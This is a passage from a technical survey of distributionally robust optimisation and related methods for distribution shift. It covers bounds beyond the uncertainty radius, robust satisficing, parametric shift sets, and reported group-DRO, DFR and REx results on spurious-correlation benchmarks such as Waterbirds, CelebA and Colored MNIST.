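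Their fix squares the gradient for each example before averaging, so that positive and negative gradients no longer cancel, and then extrapolates the penalties across environments as REx does with risks. Yoshida and Slavakis report better accuracy than other versions of IRM on simulated data and four image datasets. But the new penalty also disappears if the network fits every training example perfectly, because each example's gradient is then zero, and extrapolating from zero penalties still gives zero.

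Other work tries to obtain better environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a 2022 method that uses additional information about each example to infer environments when nobody has labelled them. ZIN assumes that the training environments are mixtures of a fixed number of basic ones. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, construct environments from reasoning problems that share a logical structure. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) deliberately varies the strength of misleading patterns in text, because IRM can reject a pattern only if it differs between training environments. This works for patterns that the designer has thought of, and Sagawa and colleagues also choose their groups based on such patterns.

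David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, still defends its principle. But in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited, because a single label contains too little information to identify a stable mechanism and because the optimisation problem is so hard that researchers had to use approximations. Lopez-Paz also regards the choice of environments as a central obstacle, for which there is no general recipe.

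## Theory: what is guaranteed when the test data fall outside the set

When the deployment distribution falls outside the uncertainty set, DRO's guarantee no longer applies. A model may keep some protection if the distribution is only slightly outside the set and the loss does not change too quickly. How much protection remains depends on the kind of set, and some sets offer none.

### A bound beyond the radius

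Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the deployment distribution, and let $D$ be the type-1 Wasserstein distance between them. Suppose $D$ is larger than the radius $\rho$. Suppose also that the loss has a slope of at most $L$, so that moving a data point by one unit of distance changes its loss by at most $L$. Then

$$R_Q(\theta)\;\le\;\max_{Q'\in\text{ball}}R_{Q'}(\theta)+L\,(D-\rho).$$

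The proof mixes the two distributions:

1. Let $M=(1-t)P+tQ$, where $t=\rho/D$. If a new scanner shifts every reading by 0.3 and the radius is 0.1, $M$ consists of two thirds old readings and one third new ones.
2. To turn $P$ into $M$, leave a share $1-t$ of the probability in place and move the rest as the cheapest plan would. This costs $tD=\rho$, so $M$ sits on the edge of the ball, and the model's risk on $M$ is at most its worst-case risk.
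3. To turn $M$ into $Q$, move the remaining share $1-t$. This costs $(1-t)D=D-\rho$.
4. Each unit of distance adds at most $L$ to the risk, so the risk on $Q$ exceeds the risk on $M$ by at most $L(D-\rho)$.

For other Wasserstein balls, the same bound follows if we move every data point a fraction $\rho/D$ of the way to its destination, provided that the points in between are possible data.

In the example from the section on Wasserstein balls, the steep linear model has $\theta=2$ and an average training loss of 0.5, and the flat one has $\theta=0.5$ and an average loss of 0.6. Here $L$ equals $|\theta|$ and the worst-case risk is the average loss plus $\rho|\theta|$, so the bound becomes the average loss plus $|\theta|D$. The radius cancels out, so it matters only because it affects which model DRO selects. At a radius of 0.1, DRO selects the flat model. The scanner's shift of 0.3 is three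 times that radius, but the flat model's risk is still at most 0.75, while the steep model's could reach 1.1.

The bound is less useful when $L$ is large or unknown. Error rates have no finite $L$, because a tiny move across the decision boundary turns a right answer into a wrong one. Distances between images can also be large. In the earlier pixel example, a scanner moved each image by 2.8. With a radius of 0.3 and $L=1$, the bound adds 2.5 to the worst-case risk, while giving two labels equal probability has a logistic loss of only 0.69. Changes in outcomes also count towards $D$, so if the designer has forbidden them by assigning them an infinite distance, the bound is infinite for any deployment with a different mix of outcomes.

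### Reweighting balls and unseen data

The mixing argument also works for a reweighting ball as long as the deployment distribution stays inside the training support. With the chi-square divergence, a mixture that contains a share $t$ of deployment data has $t^2$ times the deployment distribution's divergence $D$. The largest share that fits in the ball is therefore $t=\sqrt{\rho/D}$. The mixture's risk is $(1-t)R_P+tR_Q$, which cannot exceed the worst-case risk $W$. Rearranging gives

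$$R_Q\le R_P+(W-R_P)\sqrt{D/\rho}.$$

In the earlier example with losses of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the worst-case risk at radius 0.09 was 1.3. A deployment that consists only of the hardest example has a divergence of 1.5, so the bound on its risk is $1+0.3\sqrt{1.5/0.09}\approx 2.22$. Its actual risk is 2.

This fails once deployment includes data outside the support, because the divergence is then infinite and no mixture with a positive share of deployment data fits in the ball. Two models with the same loss on every possible training example have equal worst-case risks at every radius, however badly one of them does on the new scanner's images. A low worst-case risk therefore does not limit the loss after the scanner arrives. Limiting the loss's slope would restore a guarantee, but we would then have to measure how far the data moved, which the divergence does not do.

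Zeng and Lam suggest centring the ball on a smoothed version of the sample, which gives some probability to values between and around the observed ones. Smoothing adds an approximation error, and the smoothed distribution still describes the training environment.

### The cost of a larger radius

A designer could try to avoid these problems by making the ball so large that it must contain the deployment distribution. The guarantee would then hold, but the model might be worse. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much the DRO model's risk in deployment exceeds that of the best available model there. Two of its terms depend on the radius:

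$$L\,(D-\rho)_+ \;+\; \Lambda_\rho.$$

The term $L(D-\rho)_+$ is $L$ times the distance by which the shift exceeds the ball's radius, so it is zero once the ball contains the deployment distribution. The penalty $\Lambda_\rho$ is the gap between worst-case and ordinary risk for the model that is best in training, and it never decreases as the radius grows. Increasing the radius beyond $D$ can therefore only weaken the bound. The other terms are a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and the difference between the lowest achievable risks in the training and deployment environments.

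The simplest example has one coefficient $\theta$ between 0 and 1, a reading $z$, and a loss of $|1-\theta z|$. Every training reading is 1, so ERM gives $\theta=1$ and has no training loss. DRO also gives $\theta=1$ for any radius below 1. Above 1, it gives $\theta=0$, so the reading has no effect and the loss is always 1. If the readings in deployment are 1.5, a radius of 0.5 is enough to cover them, and the loss is 0.5. A radius of 1.1 also covers them, but the loss doubles to 1 because the set now includes readings near zero and above 2, which never occur.

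In this example, no radius improves on ordinary training. Increasing the radius up to 0.5 lowers the shift term by as much as it raises the penalty, and beyond 0.5 only the penalty changes. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) defines a similar threshold more generally, as a critical radius at which the robust problem degenerates. The paper's bounds become vacuous if the chosen radius is too large compared with this critical radius.

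### A worst case that no hospital would produce

A large set can also contain environments that make no practical sense. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a model that predicts whether a patient has a disease from a laboratory test result and from whether a doctor ordered the test. The order is informative because doctors test sick patients more often. In the simulation, half of the patients are sick, doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, and the model is 75% accurate.

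Another hospital may have a different policy for ordering tests. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) gives a way to estimate how much this could harm a model's performance. The designer chooses which part of the data may change, here the ordering of tests, and which variables must keep their distribution, here the presence of disease. The method then finds the subpopulation of a given size on which the model performs worst.

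Even a subpopulation of 20% can consist entirely of healthy patients who had a test and sick patients who had none, because 27% of the healthy patients were tested and 27% of the sick patients were not. As Thams and colleagues point out, the worst case is then a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Training against this set would make the model rely less on test orders, even though they are informative under any sensible testing policy.

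Thams and colleagues propose describing the possible shifts with a few parameters instead. In the simulation, the log-odds that a doctor orders a test are

$$-1+2Y+\delta_0+\delta_1Y,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. The parameter $\delta_0$ changes testing for everybody and $\delta_1$ adds a further change for the sick. Both are zero in training. The designer limits these parameters, finds the worst case, and asks medical experts whether it could happen. If not, the designer narrows the limits and repeats the process.

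| Allowed changes | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Testing as in training | 75% |
| Any $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ | All healthy and no sick patients tested | 16% |
| Any $\delta_0$, with $\delta_1$ between −1 and 1 | Nobody tested | 50% |
| $\delta_0$ between −1.05 and 1.05, with $\delta_1=0$ | Testing falls from 50% to about 30% of patients | 69% |

Doctors can judge whether a hospital might cut testing from 50% to 30% of patients, while few people could judge whether a chi-square radius of 0.5 is realistic. But narrowing the limits on such changes raises the reported worst-case accuracy even if the excluded changes could happen. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case will be misleadingly optimistic if the set omits important changes. Their shifts also have the same support as the training data, so they do not cover a new kind of laboratory test.

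Their method evaluates a model that has already been trained. They tried it on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for how often features such as baldness, glasses and lipstick occur. When they limited the length of the parameter vector to 2, the worst shift they found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. The method uses a quadratic approximation that is reliable only for small shifts. At a limit of 10, the approximation predicted an accuracy of 46.6%, but the true figure was 64.8%. Reweighting the original data gave a much closer estimate of 62.5% for the same shift.

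### Why training data cannot set the radius

Suppose two hospitals have identical training data. The first will replace its scanner next year, which will shift every reading by 0.3, and the second will keep its old one. Ignoring sampling error, the right radius is 0.3 for the first hospital and zero for the second. Any rule that computes the radius from training data alone gives both hospitals the same radius, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

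Cross-validation, which keeps the radius that does best on held-out training data, is such a rule. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that it assumes the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it measures sampling error but not distribution shift. The radii that Kuhn and colleagues base on sample size have the same limitation.

Zeng and Lam extend their no-shift bound by setting the radius to the size of the shift plus an allowance for sampling error, as in the earlier triangle-inequality argument. For a type-1 Wasserstein ball, the DRO model's risk in deployment exceeds the best model's by at most twice the radius times the slope of the best model's loss. The usual ERM bound depends on the steepest loss in the class. Ignoring sampling error, if the best model's slope is 0.5, the steepest slope is 10 and the shift is 0.3, the DRO bound is 0.3 and the ERM bound is about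 3. Both are upper limits, so ERM may do much better than its bound. Setting the radius this way also requires knowing the distance to a test distribution that the designer has not yet seen.

Holding out whole sites, like the blocks of California in the house-price example, helps only if the next change resembles the differences between past sites. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department records, which cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care because some events there never happen in an emergency department. A later section covers the measured sizes of real shifts.

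### What no method can achieve

If anything may change between training and deployment, no method can guarantee good results. Suppose every deployment input is of a kind that never occurred in training, and the outcome is either yes or no. In one possible world the outcome is yes for all these inputs, and in another it is no. The training data are the same in both worlds, so an algorithm produces the same classifier in both, and its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. In at least one world it is therefore wrong at least half the time, no better than tossing a coin. More training data would not help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

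Most real problems lie between this extreme and full knowledge of the possible shifts. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study linear models in which the true coefficients stay fixed but the inputs shift between environments. Hidden causes may affect both the inputs and the outcome, so a correlation in the training data may not reflect a true coefficient. The training environments determine the true coefficients only in directions in which the inputs shifted. In other directions, many coefficients fit the training data equally well, and each implies a different worst-case risk. The training data therefore only partly identify the worst-case risk, even if the designer knows exactly how large the shift can be.

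Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case twice, over the possible shifts and over all the coefficients that fit the training data. Suppose one input never shifted in training, its true coefficient could be anything between $-c$ and $c$, and the model gives it a coefficient of $b$. If the mean squared shift in this input can be as large as $\gamma'$, it adds

$$\gamma'\,(c+|b|)^2$$

to the worst-case risk. For example, let $c=1$ and let the input shift by 2, so that $\gamma'=4$. A model with $b=0.5$ can have 9 added to its risk, because the true coefficient might be $-1$ and the prediction would then be off by $2\times1.5=3$. With $b=0$, the added risk is only 4.

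No algorithm can avoid that 4. The best achievable risk grows in proportion to $\gamma'$ for shifts in new directions, but levels off for shifts in directions seen during training, however large those shifts become. The best model ignores the affected inputs when the new shift is large, but still makes some use of them when it is small, because their correlation with the outcome helps prediction. A designer has to supply limits on both the shift and the unknown coefficients, and without a limit on the coefficients the worst-case risk can be infinite.

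Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained on undisturbed cells and on cells with one of the three predictor genes switched off. When the test cells had the same gene switched off, anchor regression and a related method, which protect against stronger versions of the shifts seen in training, did best. Once some test cells had a different predictor gene switched off, these methods did worse than ordinary least squares. The method of Kostin and colleagues did best on these mixtures, and its lead grew with the share of new shifts. Its optimality proof covers only the linear setting, so the result is encouraging evidence, from one kind of data, that the idea works more widely.

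### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing does without a radius. The designer chooses an acceptable loss $\tau$, and the method looks for the model whose loss exceeds it most slowly as the data move away from the sample $\hat P_n$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,k\ge0}\;k\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_Q(\theta)-\tau\le k\,W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\ \text{ for every } Q.$$

The number $k$ measures the model's fragility. The guarantee holds at any distance but weakens steadily as the distance grows. Li and colleagues compare satisficing with DRO and prove that the satisficing bound contains $kD$ plus the extra training loss that the designer accepts, where $k$ is never larger than $L$. Satisficing reduces the slope $k$, while DRO reduces the distance in the bound.

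In the example with readings of 1, a designer who accepts a training loss of 0.2 gets $\theta=0.8$. If the readings rise to 2, the loss is 0.6, compared with 1 under ordinary training. If they fall to 0.5, the loss is also 0.6, compared with 0.5 under ordinary training. Satisficing finds a compromise that DRO misses, because DRO switches directly from $\theta=1$ to $\theta=0$. Whether the compromise helps depends on the direction of the shift.

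To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues give both the same partial information about the shift. When its size is known but not its direction, they set the DRO radius to that size and $\tau$ to the worst loss that the ordinary model could have within the same distance. The DRO ball then contains the deployment distribution, so the shift term in the DRO bound is zero. The satisficing bound still includes $k$ times the size of the shift. Since the two methods' penalties are nearly equal in large samples, DRO has the better theoretical guarantee.

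This was checked in a simulated shop that stocks two products, where running out of product 2 costs more than running out of product 1. An ordinary type-1 Wasserstein ball gives the same answer as ERM in this problem, so the set was restricted to normal distributions with a different mean. Across 500 random directions, satisficing generally had higher losses than both DRO and ERM. DRO did not beat ERM in every direction, because it ordered more of product 2, which was a mistake when demand rose mainly for product 1.

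The comparison changes when the designer knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size. DRO then uses the guessed distance as its radius, and satisficing uses the ordinary model's loss at the guessed distribution as $\tau$. If the guess is far too small, the deployment distribution lies well outside the DRO ball, and satisficing has the better bound. The proof requires the guessed distance to be at most $1-k/L$ times the true distance, or 60% of it when $k/L=0.4$. If the guess is correct or too large, DRO's bound has no shift term but a larger penalty, and the theory does not determine which method is better.

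The shop simulation showed the same pattern when demand rose mainly for product 2. Satisficing could beat DRO when the guess was much too low, but DRO did better when the guess was too high. When demand rose mainly for product 1, larger guesses eventually made both methods worse than ERM, and satisficing worsened faster. Knowing the direction therefore did not ensure that satisficing was the better choice.

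Which method did better also depended on costs. In another simulation, ten stores ordered stock in advance and could later move it between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand rose in a known direction by an amount the planner had to guess. When advance orders cost 5 per unit, satisficing was cheaper than DRO if the guess was much too low. If the guess was too high, DRO led to such large orders that it cost substantially more than both satisficing and ERM. When advance orders cost 20 per unit, DRO led to more cautious orders and could be cheaper than satisficing.

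## Controlled experiments: shifts built by the researchers

Researchers can ensure that the closeness assumption holds by building the shift themselves. They choose or construct a dataset in which a misleading pattern, such as the background behind a bird, predicts the label in most training examples. They then label the groups, train with group DRO and measure accuracy in each group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on a test distribution made up only of the hardest group, which is one of the mixtures in group DRO's uncertainty set. If the method fails, the cause is therefore the training or a shortage of examples. Success shows that the optimisation works, but not whether real deployments fall inside the set.

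### Three datasets with a misleading pattern

Sagawa and colleagues ran the founding study on three datasets. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. The smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a model can do well by associating blond hair with women. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in the contradictions. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, whose second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

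Sagawa and colleagues took networks already trained on large collections of images or text and trained them further on each dataset. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | To convergence | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
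| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | To convergence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | To convergence | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

At convergence, ERM and group DRO both classify at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. Both objectives are then close to their minimum, and group DRO does no better than ERM on CelebA and less than one point better on MultiNLI. With regularisation, the network can no longer fit every example. Under a strong penalty on CelebA, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group, blond men, falls to 40.4%, while group DRO's worst-group training accuracy is 93.4%.

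Group DRO's improvement over ERM depends heavily on which ERM model it is compared with. On Waterbirds, early stopping meant a single pass through the data, and ERM then classified only 6.7% of its worst group correctly. Group DRO's lead is 79 points over that model but 26 points over ERM trained to convergence. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately, using worst-group accuracy on validation data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was then 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM, 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 47.8%, and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.4%.

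With a strong penalty, the correction for small groups also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only about one point.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested what happens when the designer has an imperfect idea of the misleading pattern. They replaced the gender label in CelebA with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% over the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM. The groups can therefore be somewhat wrong, as long as they still separate most of the examples that break the pattern.

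### Why weights have little effect on large networks

Group DRO changes the weights of the training examples as it learns. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that for large models these weights may hardly affect the final result. The theory covers any method that repeatedly reweights the examples, including group DRO, CVaR and fixed group weights.

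The simplest case is a linear model with more coefficients than training examples, trained on squared error. Each training step adds a multiple of each training input to the coefficients. The weights affect these multiples, but if the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of the inputs fits every label.

Suppose the coefficients start at zero and there are two training examples, with inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and outcomes 1 and 0. Training can only reach models of the form

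$$a(1,0,1)+b(0,1,1)=(a,\,b,\,a+b).$$

To fit both outcomes, we need $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=0$, so $a=2/3$ and $b=-1/3$. The final coefficients are $(2/3,-1/3,1/3)$ whether the second example has 1% of the weight or 99%.

For classification with a logistic loss, the coefficients grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This classifier doesn't depend on the weights either. Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models during training. With squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that the difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network shrinks towards zero as the width grows.

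A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it clearly worsens the fit. If the penalised network's training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from ERM's by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus an error that shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model trained on six images of digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same coefficients. They still did with a small penalty, but not with one a hundred times larger, which kept the training loss above zero.

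This agrees with most of the results of Sagawa and colleagues. One exception is Waterbirds, where group DRO beat ERM by 17 points even though both fitted the training data perfectly. The theory assumes extremely wide networks and unlimited training time, and real networks satisfy neither condition exactly. It also does not rule out other remedies, and Zhai and colleagues suggest more varied data, a better starting network, or a loss that enforces a wider margin for small groups.

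### Outliers when the groups have no labels

Without group labels, a designer can use CVaR or a chi-square ball, which give more weight to examples with high losses. Some of these examples belong to neglected groups, but others are mislabelled. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studied how much the mislabelled examples matter on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years.

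On the original 5,049 training records, both forms of DRO did worse than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated between passes through the data. Zhai and colleagues then trained an ERM model, deleted the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. DRO became stable and accurate on the remaining records. The procedure may also delete correct records of unusual people, so this result alone does not prove that bad records caused the problem. But the researchers then reversed 20% of the remaining labels at random. ERM did slightly worse, while both forms of DRO became much less accurate and less stable.

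Distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO) ignores the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. With a batch of 100, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$, it drops the example with the highest loss and averages roughly the next ten losses.

On CelebA, with 16 overlapping groups, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% for ERM, 66.4% for CVaR and 72.2% for CVaR with DORO. Average accuracy was 95.0%, 82.8% and 92.9% respectively, so DORO also recovered most of what CVaR had lost. With the chi-square ball, DORO raised worst-group accuracy only from 67.8% to 68.3%. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, worst-group accuracy was 64.6% for ERM, 63.9% for CVaR and 68.0% for CVaR with DORO, though the confidence intervals overlap.

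DORO may also discard examples from the groups it is meant to protect. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1% could remove the whole group if its examples have the highest losses. In the experiments, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as $\varepsilon$ increased, peaking at 0.5%.

The size of this group also limits the CelebA results as evidence for DRO's guarantee. CVaR did best at $\alpha=0.1$, where its set contains only subpopulations that make up at least 10% of the training data. The smallest group is smaller than that, so a test on it alone lies outside the set, and the worst-case bound does not guarantee the improvement there. Zhai and colleagues also needed group labels in the validation data to choose among the trained models, and they found no satisfactory way to choose without them.

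### Balancing the groups instead

A much simpler approach is to discard data until every group is as small as the smallest one, then train as usual. For Waterbirds, this leaves four groups of 56, or 224 of the 4,795 images. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with group DRO and with balanced sampling, which keeps all the data but draws equally often from each group. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

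| Dataset | Examples left after discarding | ERM | Balanced sampling | Discarding data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 224 of 4,795 | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 5,548 of 162,770 | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 9,126 of 206,175 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 50,924 of 269,038 | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Average | | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

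Group DRO has the highest average because of MultiNLI, the only dataset on which its lead over balancing was statistically significant. On the other three, discarding data averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because its misleading pattern is mild. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway, and balancing discards 96% of the data to remove a pattern that seldom matters. Group DRO can make a less drastic change by adjusting its weights.

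ERM also does far better here than in the founding study. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy is 85.5%, against 63.7% for the tuned model of Sagawa and colleagues, and group DRO's lead falls from 28 points to less than 2. On CelebA, the lead falls from 41 points to 7. Both teams used the same type of network and chose models by worst-group validation accuracy, but Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes. That wider search is the most likely explanation, so much of the original gap probably came from how Sagawa and colleagues tuned ERM. On MultiNLI, group DRO still leads by about 10 points.

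Discarding data is also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO. It also depends less on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for discarding, 10.3 for group DRO and 12.0 for balanced sampling. Zhai and colleagues' theory helps to explain the difference, because deleting an example changes which model fits all the data, while changing its weight does not.

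*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, when the data have heavy tails, cutting all groups to the same size can reduce the worst-group error of max-margin classifiers. With such data, a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these can tilt the boundary towards the misleading feature.

All these methods rely on group labels to choose a model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 for discarding data. The Waterbirds validation set makes the choice easier than it would be in practice, because Sagawa and colleagues placed half of its waterbirds on land, compared with 5% in training. They warn that tuning would be noisier with a validation set as unbalanced as the training data.

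### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) changes even less. It trains a network with ERM, then retrains only the last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The idea is that the network has already learned to recognise both the bird and the background, but its last layer relies too much on the background.

In recent comparisons, DFR performs about as well as group DRO or slightly better. *SAGE* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 92.9% for DFR and 89.9% for group DRO on Waterbirds, and 88.3% and 88.9% respectively on CelebA. The balanced data for DFR usually come from the validation set, which for Waterbirds should contain more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. Some of DFR's advantage on Waterbirds may therefore come from extra examples.

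Group DRO's results have held up well. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, within one percentage point of the tuned results in the original study. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes the early-stopped version as the most competitive form of group DRO.

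### Retests with eight minority examples

These benchmarks have dozens or thousands of examples in the smallest group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested far smaller minority groups. Each had 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for the versions with two minority groups.

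| Task and misleading pattern | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square; brightness of the background | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Smiling or not; a watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Blond or not; gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Cancer in tissue images; the hospital's colour tint | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |

Group DRO helped a great deal on two tasks, made almost no difference on hair colour and slightly worsened results on the smiling task. The test distributions were still mixtures of the labelled groups, so the closeness assumption held throughout. But eight images give little information about a group, and with only two for validation, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it very hard to choose a good model.

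The comparison puts both group DRO and DFR at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks already trained with ERM, whereas designers normally use it from the start, and they gave DFR no held-out data. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to develop, did best overall, reaching 88.3% on the squares, 51.2% on smiling and 52.1% on hair colour. This method generates altered images that change the network's answer, has an expert judge whether the true label has changed, and adds the images that the network misclassified to the training data. In the experiments, the expert was a network trained on balanced data, which gave the method information that the 800 images did not contain.

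### Changes inside a group

Even in a controlled experiment, the test distribution lies in the set only if each group's test images resemble its training images. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) broke this condition by splitting the data so that the minority groups differed between training and testing. Existing robust methods consistently failed on these versions of the benchmarks.

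Jo and colleagues' remedy is to put a type-∞ Wasserstein ball around each group while still allowing any mixture of groups. They measure distance between the network's features and make each radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's sample size. On Waterbirds, the ball around the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times as wide as the ball around the largest group, which has 3,498 images. They report strong results on both the shifted and the standard benchmarks. But the designer still has to choose the overall scale of the radii, and a small group may change by more than a radius based on its sample size allows.

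A minority group may also be missing from training altogether. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares two versions of Waterbirds. CVaR had a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% when 95% of the training birds appeared on their usual background, and 58.0% when all of them did. The second training set has no waterbirds on land, and reweighting cannot add any.

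### Colored MNIST: a test environment outside the set

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST so that the closeness assumption fails. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and every digit is red or green. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Green digits have an 80% chance of carrying the label for 5 to 9 in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test time.

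| Rule | Error at 80% | Error at 90% | Worst case in training | Error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use colour | 20% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Use shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Group DRO over the two training environments selects colour over shape, because the worst training error is 20% for colour and 25% for shape. In any mixture of these environments, a green digit has an 80% to 90% chance of having the label associated with green, so the test environment is far outside the set of mixtures. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports the following accuracies in per cent.

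| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| REx, variance penalty | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Network that sees only grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Krueger and colleagues also varied the strength of the REx penalty, which makes the training risks more equal. Of the settings they compared, a penalty of 100 gave the lowest worst-case risk over the two training environments, so DRO would choose that model. Stronger penalties raised the training risks but made performance more consistent when the link between colour and label changed, so the model DRO would choose was not the one that transferred best.

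REx can succeed here because it extrapolates beyond the training environments. Weights of 8 on the 80% environment and −7 on the 90% environment give $8\times80\%-7\times90\%=10\%$, which is the test environment. The same weights give the colour rule an error of 90% and leave the shape rule at 25%. If REx allows weights as low as −7, its set of environments includes the test environment and it prefers the shape rule. A designer who didn't know about the reversal would have no reason to choose −7 rather than −1, which gives the colour rule an extrapolated error of only 30%.

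Grouping the same images differently would also solve the problem. If the designer forms four groups from label and colour, the test environment is a mixture of them, because some training digits already have the less common colour for their label. *Optimal Transport Reweighting*, where colour is the labelled misleading attribute, reports a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for group DRO on Colored MNIST, close to the limit of 75%. Closeness can therefore depend on the choice of groups as well as on the data. This grouping requires the designer to suspect colour beforehand.

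Some of the published REx comparison also relied on tuning with test data. In trials that varied the proportions of digits or colours, Krueger and colleagues drew 340 random settings for each case. When the training environments differed greatly, IRM never beat 50% accuracy, and REx did so in only 2.0% to 23.7% of trials. When they instead chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, ERM, IRM and REx all scored about 52% in a version of the Colored MNIST benchmark. Colour predicts the label well in such held-out data, so choosing settings this way favours models that use colour, whatever their training objective.

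## Experiments on language models and reinforcement-learning agents

In work on language models and agents, an environment can be a source of training text, a level of difficulty, a population of users with its own preferences, or a task in which an agent acts. Researchers apply the same worst-case objective to these environments, but they often test the trained model on tasks outside them. DRO's guarantee does not explain a good score on such a test, though the score may still be useful.

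### Choosing the mix of training text

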